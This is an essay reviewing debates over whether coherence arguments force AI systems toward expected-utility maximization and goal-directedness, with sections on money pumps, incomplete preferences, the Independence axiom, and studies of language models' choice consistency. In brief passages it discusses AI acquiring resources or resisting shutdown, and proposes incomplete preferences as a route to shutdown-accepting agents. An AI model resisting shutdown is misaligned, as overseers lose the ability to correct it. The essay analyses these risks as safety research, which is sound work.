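The robot gets one point of utility, U, for each second it follows its table. Suppose the table leads it to twitch left, right and left again, for a total of 3. Any other sequence departs from the table at least once, so it scores 2 at most. The robot therefore maximizes its utility by doing what it was going to do anyway.

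This sum works only if the robot can't affect how long it goes on scoring. If staying still for the first second would save enough battery for another hour of twitching, the robot would lose one point and gain thousands. To avoid this problem, we can assign a utility of 1 to every complete history in which all the actions match the table, and 0 to every other history. Following the table then has an expected utility of 1, the maximum possible, even if chance decides everything else.

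So the robot is an expected-utility maximizer, yet it won't gather resources or resist being switched off. Nobody can exploit it either, since it is hard to identify any goal it has. The same method gives a utility function for a rock, or for the woman who pays three pence to end up where she started. Fallenstein's ban on preferences about "I" doesn't rule out such a function, because the function can refer to a particular machine in a particular place.

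This is compatible with the VNM theorem, whose axioms restrict how an agent ranks lotteries over outcomes but allow it to rank the outcomes themselves in any consistent order. When each outcome is a complete history of the universe, an observer can always say that the agent chose the history it liked best. Circular preferences would be easier to detect if outcomes were snapshots of the world at one moment, but a snapshot leaves out much of what people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would be limited to snapshots.

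Twitching doesn't show that a robot lacks intelligence, because the robot could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its twitches. Shah readily agreed that nobody would build such a thing. But then the reason to expect goals is what people choose to build, rather than a theorem. This objection applies less to Omohundro's argument because, as Shah pointed out, Omohundro assumes that an AI has goals to begin with.

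Yudkowsky later replied in a comment that Shah had missed how the argument works. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, strengthens whatever behaviour leads to good scores. Running in circles scores badly in almost any environment, so training would remove a preference for histories that contain circles. Another commenter answered that this fills the gap Shah had identified. If training makes AIs care about outcomes, the rest of the argument works, but that claim about training needs its own defence. The claim is plausible for systems trained to complete long tasks, and less obvious for other kinds of AI.

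### Pressure toward coherence

Katja Grace (2021) accepted Shah's construction in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* but thought people had drawn too much from it. Coherence may be compatible with every possible behaviour and still make some behaviours much more likely than others. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it.

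In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the classes. The program may prefer exactly this sequence of purchases. But if its internal workings favour better memberships and lower bills, and only weigh the two differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards. That gives the program, or whoever built it, a reason to change how it chooses.

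Grace also guessed that a creature becoming more coherent would want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in getting it. For example, a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of purchases, or an unrelated desire such as riding dolphins. This kind of change makes the creature more goal-directed, so Grace concluded that pressure toward coherence is usually also pressure toward goal-directedness.

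She didn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the common Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions an agent must meet before it will reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make the problem a priority, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to change its own preferences. The third condition can fail because an agent that approved every trade in a circle could conclude that losing the penny was good.

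When Grace and Shah discussed the essay, they found they mostly agreed. Coherence can turn an agent that weakly has goals into one that strongly has them. Shah objected to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all.

Ronny Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. A short program that prints "twitch" again and again predicts the twitching robot just as well as a much longer one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the twitch that the contrived utility function ranks highest. But you can usually predict a chess program better by asking what you would play if you wanted to win than by tracing its code by hand.

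Shah replied that some of his relatives have no better model of a laptop than as something pursuing goals, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This counts against defining goals by what a particular observer finds useful. Fernandez's other definition, based on the shortest program that predicts a system's behaviour, depends less on the observer, but it leaves open whether advanced AI will be goal-directed. Fernandez expected that most systems more intelligent than us would be, but left the argument for later.

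Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought Grace had skipped the prior question of what it means for a real system to be a coherent expected-utility maximizer. She had tried to show that preferences are more than behaviour by comparing two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy where they are. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but only the second is likely to drive off once its occupants settle their conflict. Ngo objected that nobody can yet identify the equivalent of the two passengers inside an AI. Grace suggested in a footnote that a preference might be a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thought this defined preferences by behaviour again, which brought back Shah's objection.

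Ngo compared utility to the health points of game characters, who die when their points run out. One can prove theorems about health points, and they clearly have something to do with health, but that doesn't make them a well-defined property of human beings. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should prioritize patients as if the patients had health points. Ngo granted that this might help with triage, but thought it would be a mistake to design an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible. The comparison doesn't weaken the pressure Grace describes on an AI that has conflicting aims, but it does mean that we can't yet look inside a system and check how much that pressure has changed it.

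### Measuring the choices of language models

Researchers can check whether an AI's choices fit the axioms. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers. They found that larger, more capable models had more coherent preferences, as one would expect if the forecast is right.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested how often models' decisions satisfied each of the four VNM axioms. Models that generated a chain of reasoning before answering complied more often than models that didn't, across model families and sizes. Steering the models toward an emotion, through the prompt or by altering their internal activations, modestly reduced how often they complied.

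They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When it had to choose between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched abruptly to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum. The axioms don't require this, because they also allow an agent to be cautious about money. The model may have treated the question as an arithmetic problem. It was less consistent with the theory when the odds were unknown. It strongly favoured a known 50% chance of winning over a gamble with unknown odds. An expected-utility maximizer with no reason to think the unknown odds were worse would be indifferent. A prompt that induced fear made the model refuse almost every gamble.

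In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether moral choices satisfy Transitivity. They gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which described the worse wrong. Each story violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The stories came in six blocks, from more to less severe, and every model saw each block in two orders of presentation, which made 60 sets of choices. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer instead of asking each question many times.

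They counted a set as fitting a single ranking of the principles if, for every pair, the model assigned the answer the ranking required a probability of at least 50%. A stricter test required at least 90%.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking decisively, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Llama 4 | 1 |
| Grok | 1 |
| Gemini | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, but only 8 decisively. The researchers also tested a looser hypothesis, in which a model has several rankings and uses a different one each time. It fitted only 13 sets.

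Still, 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to pick a winner from each pair, and only 7! = 5,040 of them form a ranking. A model that picked each winner at random would pass about once in 416 attempts.

But a ranking need not reflect any view about morality. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order in which the two stories appeared, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block gave a different ranking or a different set of violations. In one of Grok's blocks, the ranking almost completely reversed. If the pairs followed a fixed list of principles, a model that always picked the first story would make perfectly transitive choices, and its ranking would reverse when the list did. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat Transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values. Transitivity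 is even weaker evidence of the drives that Omohundro predicted, since a model can rank wrongs consistently when asked and never try to prevent one.

Averaging can also make inconsistent answers look consistent. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models each fitted a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched no ranking the model had produced in a single set. The same problem could affect *Utility Engineering*, because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options before fitting utilities. Their result may still be right, but a good fit to averaged answers doesn't show that a model would choose consistently on any one occasion.

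All five models in the moral study answered without reasoning first. Tak and colleagues found that models satisfy the axioms least often when they answer this way, so the same five might rank the principles more consistently if they reasoned first.

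## Whether an agent can reject the axioms without loss

An AI that violates an axiom has reason to change only if the violation leaves it worse off. Bales already doubted that violating Continuity does, but an agent that violates Continuity still has a utility function for its most important concern. An agent that violates Completeness or Independence may not have a utility function even for that.

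### The egg and the wedding album

Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither to the other. If you were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. But you may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who gives this example in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), calls this a preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is slightly improved.

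Completeness rules out gaps, where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Having to choose doesn't make an agent's preferences complete, because it can choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. An agent with gaps can be modelled as having two utility functions, one favouring the egg and the other the album, and preferring an option only when both functions rank it higher. Both rank the egg plus a dollar above the egg alone, but they still rank the egg plus a dollar and the album in opposite orders, so the agent has no preference between those two.

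The money pump for such agents has two steps. You own the egg, and someone offers you the album for it. You don't prefer the egg to the album, so you may accept. He then offers you the egg back for the album and a dollar. You don't prefer keeping the album to having the egg and one dollar less, so you may accept again, and you end up with the egg you started with and one dollar less.

But your preferences don't force you to make both trades. Thornley proposes never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, once you have given up the egg, you won't take the egg minus a dollar, so you keep the album. This doesn't go against your preferences, because you had none between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

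Thornley proves that the rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose you turn down X to choose later between Y and Z. You would do this only if at least one of them is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, you must take Z under the rule, which would conflict with your preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by Transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so you wouldn't have turned X down. If an agent can't foresee the trades, Thornley attributes any loss to its ignorance, not its preferences.

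Thornley also considers a stronger money pump from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Gustafsson argues that making both trades is irrational but the second trade is not irrational by itself, so the first must be irrational. He assumes that only what can still happen affects whether a choice is rational. Thornley's rule violates this assumption, because whether you accept the egg minus a dollar depends on whether you once had the egg.

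### Is there a coherence theorem?

Thornley concludes that no theorem derives expected-utility maximization from avoiding dominated strategies alone. The VNM theorem and Savage's theorem don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show how someone can lose money on a set of bets, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The closest is the complete class theorem, which states that a policy for choosing actions in response to observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes Completeness and Transitivity. Its proof represents each policy as a list of utilities, one for each set of circumstances, and an agent with gaps in its preferences has no single utility to put in the list.

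Rohin Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, so needing them can't distinguish a theorem from an argument. He proved a small coherence theorem about an agent that names a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no series of moves can bring the agent back to its starting point with less money, its preferences are not circular. Thornley answered that a theorem's "if" clause is not something its author has to assume, and that Shah's theorem rules out circular preferences but doesn't establish expected-utility maximization. Their disagreement was partly about the word "theorem". Shah agreed that Completeness is open to doubt, and considered this the same as his own objection that coherence arguments don't show that an agent must have preferences at all.

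Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing completeness axiom himself by swapping any two goods between which an agent had no preference, in whichever direction helped complete a money pump. He didn't expect the agent to object, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule would. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of something that steers the future powerfully and is neither coherent nor dominated. He excluded rocks because a rock can't lose anything it wants. Thornley replied that a rock could be treated as an agent that is indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A but has a preferential gap between each of these and B.

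A commenter pointed out that Thornley had replaced one assumption about preferences with several about foresight and planning, and that an agent with one gap in its preferences is still almost an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley accepted both points but noted that an agent can have any number of gaps. He also thought that people who simply try to build the most powerful agent they can may well get something close to an expected-utility maximizer. He was disputing the claim that a powerful agent that starts out with gaps will later be driven to close them.

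John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences gains by completing them. Wentworth had earlier suggested that such an agent could protect itself by trading only for things it strictly prefers, but this policy can leave it worse off. Suppose that tomorrow you will have either a scratched egg and a chance to swap it for a perfect album, or a torn album and a chance to swap it for a perfect egg. The two cases are equally likely, and you have no preference about either swap. If you never trade without a preference, you will end up with a scratched egg or a torn album. If you commit today to trading in both cases, you will end up with a perfect album or a perfect egg, with the same probabilities. The commitment is clearly better, and it makes you act as if you preferred the perfect album to the scratched egg and the perfect egg to the torn album.

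The example shows that an agent does better by planning its choices together, but not that it must rank the egg and the album when it faces only one of the choices and had no warning of it. How many gaps in its preferences an agent closes therefore depends on how much it plans in advance.

Fallenstein's genie is the extreme case because it plans everything at once. It doesn't need Thornley's rule, since a table that ends with the egg minus a dollar is worse than one that keeps the egg. If it has several utility functions and can randomize between tables, any undominated table it picks will maximize some weighted average of them. It will then act like an expected-utility maximizer, but its preferences won't determine the weights. Thornley's criticism of money pumps doesn't affect Fallenstein's reasoning, which doesn't use them. But Fallenstein assumes a complete ranking, and the most obvious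 way to defend that assumption would have been a money pump.

Fallenstein later co-wrote *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper on how hard it is to design a utility maximizer that will accept shutdown but not try to cause it. Thornley has since proposed incomplete preferences as a remedy. An AI with a preferential gap between earlier and later shutdown would have no reason to give up anything to change the timing.

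### Keeping to a plan

In Yudkowsky's game, a player with the common Allais preferences pays a penny to move the switch to B and another to move it back to A. She can save the second penny by keeping to her plan and leaving the switch on B if the game continues after the die roll, even though she would take the certain $24,000 if offered that choice by itself.

*On The Independence Axiom* (Ihor, 2026) defends agents of this kind, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent must satisfy Independence if it always carries out its plans and judges each choice only by what can still happen. The player keeps the first condition and gives up the second. After the die roll she has the same options as in Choice 1, but she chooses differently because the game might have ended at noon.

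She could instead predict that she will change her mind and plan around it. Ihor first thought this would protect her too, but Thornley objected in a comment, and Ihor accepted the correction. Suppose the switch starts on B, and she knows she will want to move it to A after noon. She will pay a penny beforehand to have someone glue it in place, although she could have had the same gamble for free by leaving the switch alone. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) describes a money pump with this structure.

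Gustafsson also has an argument against the Allais choices in their better-known form, in which a coin toss decides which pair of options you get:

| Coin | Usual choice | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Tails | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |

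If you prefer the usual choice each time, you should be willing to pay a small fee for it, say a dollar. Before the toss, planning to pay for both gives you a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus a dollar in every case. Planning to take the other option both times gives you the same chances of the same prizes (the 50% is now 44.5% + 5.5%) without the fee. Dislike of risk can't justify paying the dollar. Even Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends the Allais choices, accepts a stronger dominance principle than the one Gustafsson uses here.

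A resolute agent can avoid the fee by deciding before the toss to take the free options. But if the coin lands heads, it must turn down a guaranteed million that it would rather have. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent never follows a plan when it prefers another plan still open to it, since that would mean freely acting against its own interests. Drawing on Gustafsson's later book, Thornley argued to Ihor that an agent that keeps to its plan either acts against its present preferences or has changed them, in which case its behavior no longer shows that the original preferences were harmless.

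Ihor answered that the agent's preferences never change, because they always concerned the whole course of events and not the choice at hand. This is consistent, but it makes the better option after the die roll depend on a risk that has already passed, which Fallenstein found hard to believe of someone who wants to save lives. The resolute agent therefore avoids the money pump, but this does not answer Fallenstein's objection.

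Gustafsson's argument also needs further assumptions to prove the full Independence axiom. Its weakest version shows only that if you prefer X to Y, you must not prefer a mixture containing Y to the same mixture containing X. This rules out the preferences in Yudkowsky's game, but the VNM theorem requires more. Gustafsson illustrates the difference with a theory that divides outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. A lottery's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that would be negative. Good outcomes are better than neutral ones, but an even mixture of either with a cancelling outcome is worth zero. The theory is implausible, but it satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and the weak version of Independence without maximizing the expectation of any utility function. To exclude it, Gustafsson needs a stronger dominance principle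 and Transitivity. The general argument for the full axiom also assumes Completeness, and in 2020 Gustafsson suspected that arguments of this kind couldn't establish Completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore resist part of the case for Independence as well.

### Safety nets and growing wealth

Ihor also argues that there are good reasons to want preferences that break Independence. Suppose you have a 10% chance of facing a choice between a certain gain of $5,000 and a gamble that will either double or halve your wealth. If you get $1 million in the other 90% of cases, he thinks you can afford the gamble, but if you get nothing in those cases, you should take the $5,000. A commenter replied that the million can't help you if you lose the gamble, because you receive it only when you don't face the choice. Another noted that in the Allais choices, people are more cautious,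 not less, when the rest of the lottery gives them a million.

His main example is ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters that judges bets by how fast one person's wealth will grow over time. If a coin toss either raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you bet everything each time, you will almost certainly go broke in the long run. That is a good reason not to maximize expected money. But as a commenter pointed out, someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth also refuses the bet, and that person satisfies Independence.

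Ihor replied that the two approaches differ when bets add fixed sums instead of multiplying wealth. Ergodicity economics then ignores risk, while logarithmic utility still favours caution. He argued that because the right scale depends on the whole process, changing the part two lotteries share can reverse which one is preferred. Another commenter thought the theory's real problem was Completeness, since it gives no common scale for comparing a bet that multiplies wealth with one that adds to it. Fallenstein's theorem doesn't require utility to be proportional to money, so the danger of going broke doesn't count against it.

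The other common defence of the Allais choices appeals to disappointment. Thornley replied, as Yudkowsky had, that receiving a sum with disappointment is a different outcome from receiving it without. Ihor objected that if outcomes can always be redescribed this way, no choice could ever violate the axiom. One commenter proposed removing the disappointment with a test in which the money goes to a charity and you never learn how much it received. Another said they would still make the usual choices. Nobody in the discussion knew of a study that had run this test.

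A rich definition of outcomes creates a different problem for Fallenstein. The usual money pumps offer an agent the same outcome at several points in a series of choices. But Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022), notes that if outcomes include everything the agent cares about, they may include how it came to choose, and then the same outcome can't occur at different points. Many of the lotteries in the VNM theorem may not make sense either. For example, if the parent with one car to give away cares whether a coin decided who got it, it is unclear what it would mean to win "I decided without a coin" as the prize in a coin toss. Schwarz sees no good reason to think people have preferences about such lotteries.

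This objection applies to Fallenstein, who requires Independence for every lottery because the genie might face any of them. To repair the argument, Schwarz suggests first testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money, for whom the lotteries are well defined. If maximizing expected utility is the right rule for this agent, it may also be the simplest rule that could be right for everyone. That argument would rest on simplicity and support a weaker conclusion than the "must" in Fallenstein's title.

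### One choice or many

Fallenstein ended the post by asking whether the genie should choose each action when the moment comes, foreseeing what it will do later, or choose one complete plan at the start and stick to it, and whether this makes any difference. In the comments, Richard Kennaway thought it made none, because the only way to fill in the plan is to work out the best action for every possible future. It does make a difference for an agent with the Allais preferences, since the best plan before the die roll is to leave the switch on B, but the best action afterwards is to move it to A. In ordinary cases, an agent that satisfies Independence gets the same answer both ways.

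Another commenter gave the absent-minded driver as an exception. He comes to two identical exits and can't remember at either one whether it is the first. In the standard version, he gets 0 for turning off at the first exit, 4 for turning off at the second and 1 for passing both. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1−p) + p², which is highest when p = 2/3. But if he works out at an exit how likely it is to be the first, he can arrive at a different p. Kennaway thought the driver should not use the probability that he is at the first exit.

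Wei Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, raised a similar problem about people who don't know where in the world they are. Independence is plausible when you are uncertain which possible world is real, because what happens in worlds that aren't real shouldn't matter. But two places in the same world are both real. Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press C. The value of "I get vaccine A" depends on what your copy gets, so you can't assign it a utility by itself.

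Dai saw that we could describe the outcomes globally instead, as "both get A", "both get B" and "one gets each". The probability of being the original then plays no part in the decision. Fallenstein already uses global outcomes, which cover the whole history of the world, and excludes preferences about "I". The example is therefore better evidence for Fallenstein's restriction than against the axiom.

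In a comment, Vladimir Nesov extended the problem to every kind of uncertainty. He thought that agents in different possible worlds could cooperate, much as Fallenstein's paperclip and staple agents could before the coin toss, so an agent should choose a whole strategy rather than separate actions. Two months later Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses one policy for every observation it might make. Scott Garrabrant went further in 2022 and called expected-utility maximization a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for it assumed that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else.

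Ihor treats this as separate support for abandoning Independence. But one of his commenters replied that an updateless agent can still satisfy the axiom when it ranks policies. Such an agent has a utility function and averages over possible worlds, but does not recalculate after each observation. Dai's original theory did maximize expected utility, though he called this a placeholder where the uncertainty was about mathematics. Fallenstein's genie also chooses a complete table, so the objection applies to choosing one act at a time, not to the genie.

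Ihor concedes too much by granting that Independence is almost trivial for such a genie. A genie could rank all its tables by a formula that gives extra weight to the worst results, as some alternatives to expected utility do. It would choose only once, so nobody could money-pump it. To exclude that formula, Fallenstein must rely on the reasoning about Omega's bet, which judges an option separately for each way things might turn out. Someone who thinks a plan's value depends on how its possible results compare with one another, even though only one will happen, will reject that step.
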